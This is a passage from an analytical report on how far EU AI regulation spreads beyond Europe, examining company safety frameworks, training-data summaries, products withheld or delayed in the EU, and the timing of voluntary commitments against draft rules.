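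OpenAI itself does not give most of the credit to either law. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new framework, it described its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (OpenAI, 2026), published two days before the Commission could start fining providers, says that the company had strengthened its approach "in line with the EU framework" and that it had tested models extensively before release "for years". OpenAI has reasons to make both claims, since regulators want to see compliance and the public is more impressed by a company that was careful before it had to be. Neither claim can replace a comparison of OpenAI's old and new practices.

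Some duties in the document seem specific to one jurisdiction. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. An Irish subsidiary is responsible for compliance in the EU, and an American company is responsible in California.

### Measures on OpenAI's European pages

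Other OpenAI documents vary more in scope. In a help page titled *EU AI Act*, OpenAI tells customers not to use its services for practices that the Act bans, such as inferring employees' emotions at work. But it expects this only "where the EU AI Act applies", so on this wording an employer in Texas could use the services to infer employees' emotions, while one in Lyon could not. The page also has a form for EU customers to request technical documentation about a model.

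The same page describes hidden marks in the images and audio that OpenAI's systems generate, and mentions no territorial limit. OpenAI provides a public tool that detects the marks, so it is easy to test whether they also appear outside the EU. Someone could generate the same picture from accounts in Germany and Brazil and check both files.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is purely European in form, but anyone in the world can read it. OpenAI dated it 2 September 2026, the day before it put the model on the EU market, and named its Irish subsidiary as the provider. The summary reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text (tokens are words or parts of words) and more than a billion images. It names one large public dataset, Common Crawl, but gives only the types of websites that OpenAI's own crawler visited.

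Coded at the three levels, OpenAI's measures look like this:

| Measure | Refers to EU rules | Where it applies | Evidence of change outside the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for cyber, weapons and loss-of-control risks | Yes | Everywhere, through the model | None in the document; OpenAI builds on its own policy from 2023 |
| Assessment of harmful manipulation | Yes | Everywhere, through the model | Little; the method is still exploratory |
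| Summary of training data | Yes | Anyone can read it | Yes; OpenAI now publishes a document that the Act requires |
| Documentation on request | Yes | EU customers | None |
| Ban on uses that the Act prohibits | Yes | Where the Act applies | None |
| Marks in images and audio | Yes | Unstated | A test from two countries could supply it |

All six measures pass the first test, but only the training-data summary clearly passes the third. A study that recorded only mentions would treat all six as equal.

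### What other developers have said and published

Developers' statements about the EU code are evidence of whether they expected it to change anything. Google agreed to sign, but its head of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the EU's rules risked slowing the development and use of AI in Europe, according to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected to legal uncertainties and to "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", News From The States reported.

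A company that expects a rule to burden it presumably expects to change its behaviour, so on their face these complaints suggest that the code required more than Google and Meta were already doing. OpenAI's account of its long-standing practice suggests the reverse. But Google's and Meta's complaints were also a form of lobbying, and both companies had an interest in exaggerating the burden. Meta's refusal to sign is weak evidence of its conduct either way, because the Act binds it regardless.

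Training-data summaries are easier to compare, since every provider has to publish one. Before the Commission could enforce this duty, some companies had published no more than a paragraph or two about their training data, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*.

Enforcement seems to have made a difference. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), dated 7 August, the Irish research group AI Accountability Lab reported that many more providers had published summaries. It found 39 and believed 20 were missing. The last column of the table follows its findings.

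| Developer | EU code of practice | Training-data summary, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed in 2025; in July 2026 it said it had "contributed to and endorsed" the code | Linked from a general help page on the Act; found for GPT-5.6 Luna but not GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Anthropic | Signed in 2025 | On a dedicated page, with separate summaries for related models |
| Google | Signed in 2025, with criticism | On a dedicated page, with one summary for a family of models |
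| Microsoft | Signed in 2025 | Published; location not given |
| Amazon | Signed in 2025 | Not mentioned by AI Accountability Lab |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | Published for Grok; location not given |
| Meta | Refused in July 2025 | Not mentioned by AI Accountability Lab |
| Mistral | Signed in 2025 | On a dedicated page, with separate summaries for related models |
| DeepSeek | Not on the list in September 2026 | None found |

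Companies that sign the code can write a separate summary for Europe or, like OpenAI, use one text for several laws. An analyst therefore can't tell from a signature how a company has arranged its public safety documents, and can't infer Anthropic's or Google's choices from OpenAI's. The analyst has to read each company's framework and classify its measures one by one.

Where a company publishes its training-data summary can suggest why it wrote one. AI Accountability Lab expected to find the summaries next to each model's other documentation, but it came across several by accident on separate pages and had to follow a chain of links to reach OpenAI's. A company that thought customers everywhere valued this information would probably display it more prominently, so these summaries appear to have been written for the EU, even though people elsewhere can read them.

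The summaries also contain little detail. The group mostly gave them a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. No provider listed the specific websites it had crawled, although the Commission asks for them in its template. Readers outside the EU therefore gained a new kind of document with little information in it. They may also be less able to act on that information. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summaries are meant to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights under EU law. A novelist in Brazil may have no such rights.

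California has had its own law on training-data disclosure since January 2026, which makes it harder to attribute these disclosures to EU influence. A summary that follows the Commission's template and says when the model entered the EU market is clearly a response to the EU, but a general description of training data on an American company's website could be a response to either jurisdiction's law.

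Chinese developers have mostly not responded to this duty. AI Accountability Lab found a summary from only one, MiniMax, and none from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu or Tencent, all of which had recently released models. Some of these companies may believe they have not placed their models on the EU market, and others may doubt that the Commission will pursue them. Either way, their users outside the EU lack even the limited disclosure that users of American models now have.

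## What withheld and region-specific products show

A company gives up customers when it keeps a product out of the EU, while mentioning the AI Act in an annual report takes almost no effort. Release decisions are therefore better evidence than documents of which EU rules a company takes seriously. American newspapers blocked European readers when the GDPR took effect. AI companies have since withheld some products from Europe and taken milder measures with others.

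### Four ways to treat Europe differently

Companies have withheld or delayed products in the EU, offered reduced versions there, or given Europeans a protection that other users lack. Two EU laws, the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), account for most of these cases. The DMA is a competition law that makes the largest technology platforms open their systems to rivals.

| Product or practice | Response | Dates | Company's stated reason | Law | Outcome |
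|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard | Delay | Opened March 2023; EU 13 July 2023 | Uncertainty about compliance | GDPR | Launched with new notices and controls |
| Apple Intelligence | Delay on iPhones | Held back June 2024; EU iPhones spring 2025 | Duty to work with rivals' products | DMA | Launched about five months after the US |
| Siri AI | Withheld on iPhones, offered on Macs | Announced 8 June 2026 | Duty to give rival assistants equal access | DMA | Still blocked in late October 2026 |
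| Meta AI | Delay, then a reduced version | US 2023; EU March 2025 | Could not train on Europeans' posts | GDPR | Text chat only at first |
| Llama multimodal models | Withheld from EU developers | Announced July 2024 | "Unpredictable" regulation | GDPR, by press accounts | Licences for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4 exclude them |
| Meta's Muse | Delay | US 8 September 2026; EU 7 December | None reported | None reported | Launched for adults |
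| OpenAI's Dots | Delay for individual subscribers | 29 September 2026; Europe 2 December | None reported for the regional limit | None reported | Launched without purchases |
| Meta's training on public posts | Right to object | EU training from May 2025 | European legal requirements | GDPR | Many users elsewhere have no such right |
| X's training on public posts | Limit on use of Europeans' data | August 2024 | Undertaking to an Irish court | GDPR | Opt-out setting available worldwide |
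| LinkedIn's training on members' data | Later start in Europe | Elsewhere 2024; EU November 2025 | None reported | GDPR | Opt-out setting in both places |
| Grok's images of real people | Block by location | January 2026 | Local law | Various, outside the AI Act | One limit worldwide, another only where such images are illegal |

Analysts can't tell whether a product has been withheld or only delayed until it is released, so they should date every entry in a table of withheld products and expect to revise it. Apple Intelligence, for example, appeared to be withheld in 2024 but was released later.

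### The laws companies blamed

Google launched Bard, its first chatbot, in March 2023. By June it was available in 180 countries, including Britain but no EU member, according to *Google forced to delay Bard rollout in the EU again* (Brinkmann, 2023). Google had planned to launch it in the EU that week. Neowin reports that Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Google because its European headquarters are in Dublin, objected that it had not seen a detailed briefing or an assessment of the risks to people's data.

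The EU launch followed on 13 July. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s AI Chatbot Bard Gets Belated European Release* (2023) reports that Google attributed the delay to uncertainty about complying with the GDPR. The Irish Times (2023) reports that Google had made changes in the meantime, including clearer notices about how it used people's data and a way to keep conversations out of human review. This is about as direct as evidence of EU influence gets, because a regulator objected, the company changed the product, and the launch went ahead. To show that the new controls also spread outside the EU, an analyst would still have to compare what Bard offered American users in May and in August.

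Britain kept the GDPR almost word for word after leaving the EU, yet its residents could use Bard from the start. In the same week that the Irish regulator objected to Bard's planned EU launch, the British regulator wrote to Google with similar concerns. It asked about the accuracy of personal data in the training material, complaints from British users, and whether children were likely to use the chatbot (ICO, 2023). Google had until 6 July to reply, and Bard stayed online in Britain throughout. The wording of the law cannot explain why Bard was released earlier in Britain, so Google probably expected the two regulators to behave differently.

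Brazil got Bard on the same day as the EU. Fortune (2023) points out that Brazil has a strong data protection law designed to align with the GDPR. An analyst who used Brazil as the comparison country would find no European delay, although EU law may have contributed to the delay in both places.

Apple's cases concern competition. In June 2024 Apple said it would withhold three features from EU users that year, including Apple Intelligence, its set of AI tools for writing and summarising. Its statement, quoted in TechRadar's *Apple won't bring Apple Intelligence to EU 'over regulatory uncertainties'*, cites the DMA and the duty to make Apple's products work with other companies'. Apple Intelligence reached EU iPhones in the spring of 2025. Mitchell's *Siri AI Delayed Indefinitely in the EU for iOS 27* (2026) reports that some of the other features from that period were still missing in June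 2026.

The dispute over Siri AI, a rebuilt voice assistant that can read a user's messages and act inside other apps, has been sharper. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) argues that the Commission's reading of the DMA would force Apple to give any rival assistant the same access without essential protections. Apple proposed an intermediary program through which rivals could work safely, to be phased in over 18 months, but the Commission refused. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that nothing in the DMA stops Apple from launching new products and that Apple had merely asked for an exemption (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*).

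Whoever is right, equal access for rival assistants is not an AI safeguard in the sense used here. Apple even claims that compliance would make its phones less safe. The Siri case can show how a company separates markets, but it is not an example of a safeguard that failed to spread.

The case most often linked to the AI Act is Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would not release its next multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, in the EU "due to the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" (*Scoop*, 2024). The announcement came five days after the EU published the AI Act. IO+ suggests that Meta later excluded EU developers from Llama 4 because of the Act's transparency and compliance requirements.

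The AI Act is unlikely to have been Meta's original reason for withholding its multimodal models from the EU, although the timing fits. Silicon Republic, citing Axios, reports that Meta was concerned about how to train on Europeans' data without breaking the GDPR. Meta also kept releasing its text-only models in the EU, as *Meta Withholds Models From Europe* notes. By Meta's own figures, the largest of these took 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, well above the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The multimodal models that Meta withheld that autumn were much smaller. A company trying to avoid the Act's heaviest duties would have withheld the large model and released the smaller ones. The Act may have given Meta another reason to keep the restriction for Llama 4 in 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models were only months away.

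The AI Act was not clearly the deciding factor in any of these cases, so they are poor evidence on whether the Act drives products out of Europe or whether its safeguards spread.

### Separate markets, one model

Siri AI is missing from iPhones in Madrid but works on Macs there. The Commission has designated the iPhone and iPad operating systems, but not the Mac's, as platforms that must meet the DMA's duties, and Apple has withheld Siri AI from the same devices. Apple can evidently switch a feature on or off by device as well as by country, and it did not need a European Siri model to do so.

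Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the rights to multimodal models from individuals who live in the EU and companies with their main place of business there, but exempts people who use a product built on the models. Under Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a company based in Texas, for example, may build a product on Llama 4 and sell it in France, and its engineers in Paris may do the work. Those engineers may not use the model for their own projects, and a French competitor may not use it at all.

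Coding Llama 4 as "withheld from the EU" would therefore be accurate for European developers but not for European users, who can use the same model through an American product. The licence clause is of very little use in a study that measures how many people a safeguard protects.

In both cases the company controls access with a setting or a contract term, so access to a product would score close to 8 on the scale for judging divisibility. This does not show that the company could limit a safeguard in the model's training to the EU.

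Meta's handling of training data suggests the opposite. In June 2024, after talks with the Irish regulator, Meta shelved a plan to train its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adult Europeans. It started using those posts only in late May 2025. Llama 4 came out in April 2025, and its model card, as ConductAtlas quotes it, lists publicly shared posts from both services among the training data. Those posts presumably came from outside the EU. If so, a decision about Europe also kept European posts out of the model that users in Texas received, because Meta did not train a separate version with them for Americans.

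Withholding a product from Europeans does not protect them from the way a company trained it. In September 2024 the Irish regulator opened an inquiry into PaLM 2, a Google model that had run Bard. The inquiry concerns whether Google met its obligations before it processed Europeans' personal data to develop the model (DW, *Google's AI model faces probe over data use in EU*, 2024). Europeans could not use Bard in the spring of 2023, but Google may still have used their data to train the model behind it.

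### Rights to object, and a filter that follows local law

People's rights over AI training are closer to the safeguards an analyst wants to compare. Meta, X and LinkedIn all train models on users' posts, and all three treat Europeans differently from other users, though not in the same way.

Before Meta started training on Europeans' posts in 2025, it notified users and gave them a form to object. Americans had no equivalent. A Meta executive told an Australian Senate inquiry in September 2024 that Australians had none either, and said Europeans had the option because of their legal framework. Under the coding used for privacy policies, this right counts as applying only to some users, and the spillover share for Australia is zero.

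In Brazil, by contrast, the data protection authority ordered Meta in July 2024 to stop training on Brazilians' posts. It lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users and offer a simpler way to object. Meta had not voluntarily extended the European right to object to Australians, who also live outside the EU, during the same period, so it probably wouldn't have done so for Brazilians without the order. The change can therefore be credited to the Brazilian authority, but also to the EU, because the authority was enforcing a law modelled on the GDPR, which is a de jure Brussels effect.

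Before the Irish regulator took X to court in August 2024, the company had given users worldwide a setting to keep their posts out of the training of Grok, its chatbot. X then agreed not to use certain posts that it had collected from people in the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area between May and August 2024. Only this extra restriction was specific to Europe. The court case cannot have caused X to add the earlier worldwide setting, although X may have added it with the GDPR in mind.

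LinkedIn also offered users outside Europe an opt-out setting when it disclosed in 2024 that it was training AI on their data. It began training on European members' data more than a year later, in November 2025, and gave them an opt-out setting too. Since then, European and American users have had much the same visible control, though for Europeans it is also backed by a legal right.

The clearest recent example of a safeguard that depends on the user's location comes from Grok. In the first days of 2026, people used it to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. On 14 January, X announced that it would stop the Grok account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing, for all users worldwide. In the same announcement, X said it would block users from generating images of real people in such clothing in places where this is illegal.

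The worldwide part of the change cannot be attributed to the EU. Britain's online safety regulator had opened an investigation two days before the change, California's attorney general announced one on the day it was made, and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok altogether. The Commission had already criticised the images in public, but it opened its formal case only on 26 January, under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The AI Act's ban on sexual deepfakes did not apply until 2 December 2026. Because so many governments acted within a few weeks and X applied the measure everywhere, comparing countries cannot isolate any one government's effect. The regional block is easier to attribute because X says it follows local law. An analyst could test this by making the same request from several countries and checking which of them had recently changed their laws.

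### Staged launches

Companies also release products country by country for reasons unrelated to the law. They may lack computing power, want to fix faults while a product has few users, or have support staff in only a few places.

Meta released Muse, a personal agent that works on a user's behalf across connected services such as email and calendars, in the United States on 8 September 2026. It launched next in Canada, then in Britain in November and the EU on 7 December, according to iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026). The article gives no legal reason for this order and notes that Muse is not currently subject to the DMA as a core platform service. Three months is a short delay, and any company adding markets one at a time might have followed the same order without an EU rule causing it, though caution about the GDPR would also fit.

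GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026) reports that, from launch, European users could choose what Muse may read, decide in a separate setting whether their conversations may help improve Meta's models, and approve each email or purchase. EU law may not be the reason for these controls. If Americans had the same setting in September, it may have owed little to the EU launch, but if they gained it in December, the case for a Brussels effect would be fairly good.

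The launch of OpenAI's Dots, assistants that run continuously on their own cloud computers, was more revealing. On 29 September OpenAI offered them to individual customers on its expensive Pro plan and to businesses on its Business Premium plan. Le Recul's *OpenAI lance les dots, des agents qui travaillent sans vous* (2026) reports that OpenAI excluded Pro customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain and gave no date for their access, while Business Premium accounts had access everywhere. OpenAI opened Dots to individuals in all the excluded places on 2 December.

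Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that the launch was limited because of the computing power Dots need and because OpenAI wanted to learn how people use them. Those reasons explain why customers on cheaper plans had to wait, but not why a Pro customer in Vienna had to wait when one in Toronto did not, or why an Austrian business could start at once. Data protection law might explain both. When a business uses a service, the business takes on much of the responsibility for personal data, whereas OpenAI answers directly to individual customers. This is a guess, but it fits the pattern better than a shortage of computing power does.

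Switzerland and Britain also make the AI Act and the DMA unlikely explanations, since neither law governs a service that a company offers only to people there. Britain is a useful check more generally, because it has a close copy of the GDPR and neither of the other two laws:

| Product | What happened in Britain | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Bard | Open almost four months before the EU | The wording of data protection law did not decide the matter |
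| Llama multimodal models | Meta planned to release them there | The same |
| Dots for Pro customers | Waited with the EU | The AI Act and the DMA were not the main reason |
| Muse | Arrived about a month before the EU | Little, since a staged launch would look the same |

ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* pointed out the Llama contrast at the time and noted how similar British data protection law was to the EU's.

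A feature can also be missing from Europe for reasons unrelated to Europe. *OpenAI Dots* (Schock, 2026) reports that Dots can so far make purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet only in the United States, so Europeans and Canadians both lack the feature. Before calling a product a reduced EU version, an analyst has to check that users in several other regions have the full one.

### Language support

Bard's arrival in the EU coincided with support for more than 40 languages, which may have made an EU launch more attractive. But a lack of translations cannot explain why Google left Ireland out. Most people there speak English, and they could not use Bard in June 2023 although it already worked in English across 180 countries.

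Siri AI offers a better test because Apple added languages but kept the regional block. On 27 October 2026, it added French, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese and Korean. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Siri AI* that iPhones, iPads and Apple Watches in the EU remained blocked, while Macs there could use the assistant in any supported language. If language had been the obstacle, iPhones in France would have gained Siri AI that day.

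Siri AI still did not support German, so a person in Berlin who speaks only German could not have made much use of it even without the DMA. Neither could someone who speaks only German in Zurich, where EU law does not apply. Attributing this group's whole loss to the DMA would overstate the law's effect.

### Pressure on regulators

Some observers suspect that companies hold back products to turn European customers against EU rules. Apple's announcement about Siri AI named the law in its headline and accused regulators of refusing to engage constructively. *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that critics saw a deliberate strategy to pressure the EU. In 2024, Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, called an earlier refusal by Apple a "stunning" declaration that the company was disabling competition, according to PocketGamer.biz's *EU*.

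The Mac version weakens Apple's security argument. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* points out that Apple is launching Siri AI on the Mac, a relatively open system where rival assistants can already run, with all the risks Apple describes. But people tend to carry their phones everywhere and keep more of their private lives on them, so Apple could reasonably want tighter limits there.

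Two facts suggest that Apple is not withholding the feature only to put pressure on regulators. Leaving the main new feature of its phones out of 27 countries is expensive for Apple. Apple has also kept Siri AI out of China, according to Engadget's *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*, and a public quarrel with regulators seems much less likely to work there. The most likely explanation is that compliance is costly for Apple and that Apple also makes as much political use of the delay as it can.

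A company's motive for withholding a product helps predict when it will launch. A company that is waiting for its engineers will launch when they finish, whether or not the rule changes. One that is bargaining may launch as soon as it gets a concession, so an analyst who sees the launch will need to check who made concessions. Apple Intelligence came to EU iPhones without any change to the DMA's text, so that delay, at least, did not depend on legislators amending the law.

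### What withholding does to the count

Withheld products also distort any comparison of how common a safeguard is, because the EU count includes only the products that comply, while counts elsewhere also include the withheld ones.

Suppose companies sell ten AI assistants worldwide, and four of them let users keep their conversations out of training. The EU then requires this setting, and the companies selling the other six withdraw them from the EU. Now 100% of the assistants sold in the EU have the setting, compared with 40% elsewhere, even though no company has changed its product. The rule may still benefit Europeans by removing assistants that lack the setting.

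In a more realistic case, three of the six companies withdraw, two add the setting for EU users only, and one adds it for everyone.

| How the analyst counts | With the setting in the EU | With the setting elsewhere | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products on sale in each place | 7 of 7 (100%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 50 points |
| Only products on sale in both places | 7 of 7 (100%) | 5 of 7 (71%) | 29 points |
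| All ten products, with withdrawn ones counted as unchanged | 7 of 10 (70%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 20 points |

The rule led three out of ten companies to add the setting for Europeans, an effect of 30 percentage points. One of those three also added it elsewhere, an effect of 10 points, so the spillover share is one-third. The earlier formula for the gap, (1 − *s*) × *T*, gives two-thirds of 30, or 20 points, which matches the last row. It does not match the first row because the two percentages there describe different sets of products.

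Using the first row's figures would also give the wrong spillover share. Adoption appears to have risen from 40% to 100% in the EU and rose from 40% to 50% elsewhere, so the share appears to be 10 ÷ 60, or 0.17, which is half its true value. Spillover makes an EU rule look weaker than it is in a comparison of places, while withdrawal makes it look stronger. The two errors can cancel out, so a plausible gap doesn't show that either is absent.

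The second row is often the easiest to produce because it needs only products that an analyst can open in both places. It is correct for those seven products, since the rule affected three of them in the EU and one elsewhere, again a share of a third. But the companies behind them chose to comply, and they may be more willing than the rest to extend a safeguard abroad. The three that withdrew may behave differently if they ever return.

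This bias would also affect a local actor's record. A British regulator whose country has all ten assistants would seem to have achieved half as much as the EU, partly because three of the worst products aren't sold in the EU. A fair comparison would either exclude those three on both sides or report them separately as products withheld from the EU.

Delays cause a milder version of the problem. Europeans never had the September version of Muse, so there is no earlier European version to compare with December's. If Meta improved a control for all its users in October, an analyst who compared the original American version with the European one would credit the improvement to the EU. The analyst can avoid this by comparing the two versions on the same day and keeping a dated list of the products missing from the EU at the time of the count.

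## Checking dates, earlier practice and local laws

A company can't have adopted a safeguard because of a rule that nobody had yet proposed, so an analyst who compares the right dates can easily rule out some explanations.

### Which date to use

A rule has at least four dates that matter: when lawmakers propose it, when they settle its wording, when it starts to apply, and when regulators can punish violations. Press reports usually give the third, but companies can respond to any of them. For the EU's code of practice, almost 21 months passed between the first draft and the start of enforcement. An analyst who looks for EU influence only from August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models began to apply, would treat a safety framework from February 2025 as independent of the EU. But the company that wrote it could already have read two drafts of the code.

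Choosing too early a start date causes the opposite mistake. EU governments proposed rules for general-purpose AI in late 2022, so nearly every frontier safeguard came after some EU proposal. The most useful date is when a company could first have read the specific requirement. Before then, the company may have expected some regulation, but it could not have been copying that requirement.

The analyst also has to allow for how long a change takes. A company can rewrite a policy in a few weeks, while a new programme of tests may take months. If new tests appear ten days after a draft is published, the company was probably already working on them. Companies that help negotiate a text also know roughly what it will contain before the public does.

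### How frontier safety frameworks began

Frontier safety frameworks are older than the rules that now require them. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

Many of the companies that published frameworks for severe risks had already promised to do so. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included publishing such a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later.

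| Date | What companies did | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first framework | |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its first version | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act |
| February 2024 | | A Californian senator introduces a bill, SB 1047 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes; sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments | Britain and South Korea host the summit |
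| September 2024 | | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 |
| November 2024 | | First draft of the EU code |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and others publish | Paris summit |
| April and May 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic revise their frameworks | |
| July 2025 | | Final EU code |
| August and September 2025 | xAI and Google DeepMind revise theirs | California enacts SB 53 |
| January 2026 | | SB 53 takes effect |
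| May 2026 | OpenAI publishes a framework for both laws | |
| January 2027 | | New York's RAISE Act takes effect |

All twelve companies had published at least a draft framework before the final EU code appeared, but more than half of the twelve frameworks came out after the code's first draft. Someone who counted frameworks in July 2025 and again in December would find twelve both times, and might miss any influence the code had while it was being drafted.

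The Seoul commitments explain those later frameworks better than the draft code does. Every company on METR's list had signed the commitments, and several published close to the deadline, including Meta, which later refused to sign the EU code.

Not every company that signed the Seoul commitments published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists companies' published policies, implies that 12 of the 20 signatories had done so by December 2025. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on its devices. Mistral had also signed the EU code but had no public framework. The code allows this because it requires at most a published summary.

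The EU may still have helped bring about the Seoul commitments. Its negotiators had agreed on the AI Act five months earlier, and a company that expects a binding duty gives up little by promising something similar voluntarily. California's SB 1047 may have had the same influence. The bill was still before the legislature when the companies signed, and it would have required developers of the largest models to publish a safety protocol. Both ideas are plausible, but testing them would require records of the negotiations or testimony from participants.

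### What the code codified and what it added

METR first reviewed frameworks in August 2024, when there were three to compare. It found nine common elements, such as capability thresholds (levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards), security for the model's weights, and conditions for halting development. The experts who wrote the EU code began work a month later, so none of the nine elements can have originated in the code, although most appear in it in some form.

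The December 2025 edition counts how many of the twelve frameworks contain each element. Google DeepMind and xAI had revised their frameworks after the final code came out, so the last column excludes them.

| Element | All 12 frameworks | The 10 last revised before the final code |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 7 |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 9 |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | 10 |
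| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | 7 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | 7 |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full capability | 7 | 6 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | 8 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 | 10 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 | 10 |

Every element was in more than half of the ten older frameworks. The last column is not completely free of EU influence, because companies wrote or revised most of those documents after the first draft of the code. METR's March 2025 edition is a useful baseline for the final text but has the same problem. The August 2024 review is less exposed to EU influence, but it covers only the first three companies to publish frameworks.

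*From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) argues that the code mainly adds precision and legal force. The code has templates, deadlines and formal structures, and it specifies which risks a company must test for, at what stage, and how to document the results. Most frameworks already had capability thresholds, so Prović's claim that thresholds set in advance are new needs qualifying. The code's wording, as quoted by METR, suggests a narrower addition, which is that the thresholds must be measurable and at least one must be a level the model has not yet reached.

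Reporting serious incidents to a regulator is a clearer addition, and it is not among METR's nine elements. A 2025 study by Stelling and co-authors maps existing industry practice onto each of the code's measures, and is a starting point for checking the rest of the safety chapter.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a disagreement about which of these additions would reach people outside the EU. The answer depends on how easily companies can divide compliance by market, and it differs between parts of the code. Testing and securing a model benefit users everywhere, but leading companies were already doing much of this. The code is more clearly responsible for reports to the AI Office, but these are easy to confine to the EU. The safeguards that spread most readily may therefore be the ones the code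 did least to bring about.

### When company practice shapes the rule

A company's framework may resemble the EU code because the code's drafters copied the company. In the autumn of 2023, EU negotiators were still deciding how to regulate general-purpose models. The European Parliament had suggested that the AI Office discuss industry's best practices with developers. France, Germany and Italy then argued for compulsory self-regulation through codes of conduct instead of untested rules. Negotiators added codes of practice to the Act in the closed talks that followed.

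Model providers also had privileged access to the drafting. They attended workshops with the experts writing the code, while other participants mostly met the experts in large online sessions where few people could speak. The experts could set the wording without the companies' consent, and they adopted some rules that many participants opposed. But a code that no leading developer signed would have been of little use. Most of the experts worked at institutions outside the EU, including Stanford, Oxford and two Canadian universities, so even an idea that first appeared in the code need not have originated in the EU.

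Prović concludes that the drafters designed the code more to give legal weight to norms that had already emerged internationally than to export new rules. Prović works for the AI Office, which has an interest in presenting the code as moderate, but METR's August 2024 review supports this conclusion.

Safeguards that resemble the code are therefore evidence of EU influence only where the code departs from earlier practice. A developer that wrote its thresholds in 2023 and signed a code with similar thresholds in 2025 may have changed nothing by signing. The code can still matter later, because a company may drop its own voluntary policy at any time.

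### Matching later changes to a text

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four serious risks. The second version, from April 2025, removed it and left the subject to other company rules, such as limits on political campaigning. The May 2026 framework covers manipulation again, in line with the EU code.

This sequence is stronger evidence of EU influence than the 2026 document alone, because the 2025 version suggests what OpenAI would have done without a rule. The third draft of the EU code already listed harmful manipulation when OpenAI removed persuasion, so the draft alone was evidently not enough to prevent the removal.

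Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the final code came out and a week before California enacted SB 53. Google attributed the change to its own research, which may be part of the explanation, but the timing and subject are also consistent with the code's influence.

NVIDIA's framework from early 2025 shows why it helps to check drafts of the EU code as well as the final text. METR lists the framework's main risks as cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion and manipulation; and unlawful discrimination on a large scale. All four were in the first draft of the code, which described the last one in nearly the same words. The final code does not require signatories to assess discrimination in every case, so an analyst who read only that version would miss the resemblance. NVIDIA did not sign the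 code, and both lists could have come from earlier research, so the resemblance is worth investigating but does not yet prove that the draft influenced NVIDIA.

The clearest responses to California's SB 53 are documents that companies wrote to comply with it. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, days before the law took effect, and kept its older policy alongside it. The law requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, so a company that used to describe its framework as a set of intentions now has a legal duty to follow it.

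Some details can help an analyst trace a passage to its source. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares the two state laws with the EU code and the Seoul commitments and finds that they agree on the main elements but differ on details such as incident-reporting deadlines and whistleblower protection.

| What a company's document contains | Text it matches |
|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation as a severe risk | EU code |
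| Harm to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage | California or New York |
| Incident reports within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | California |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | New York |
| Incident reports within 2, 5 or 10 days, depending on the harm | EU code |
| Incident reports within 15 days | California or the EU code |
| Protection for American employees who report dangers | California |
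| Capability thresholds or security for weights | None in particular, since companies had both by August 2024 |

The entry on employees depends on a change between drafts of the code. Prović notes that earlier drafts had provisions on whistleblowers, but that the final version only refers to an existing EU directive, which probably does not protect staff in the United States. A single match in the table is weak evidence, since a company may choose the shortest deadline and use it everywhere, but several matches with the same law are stronger evidence.

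### New York and Illinois

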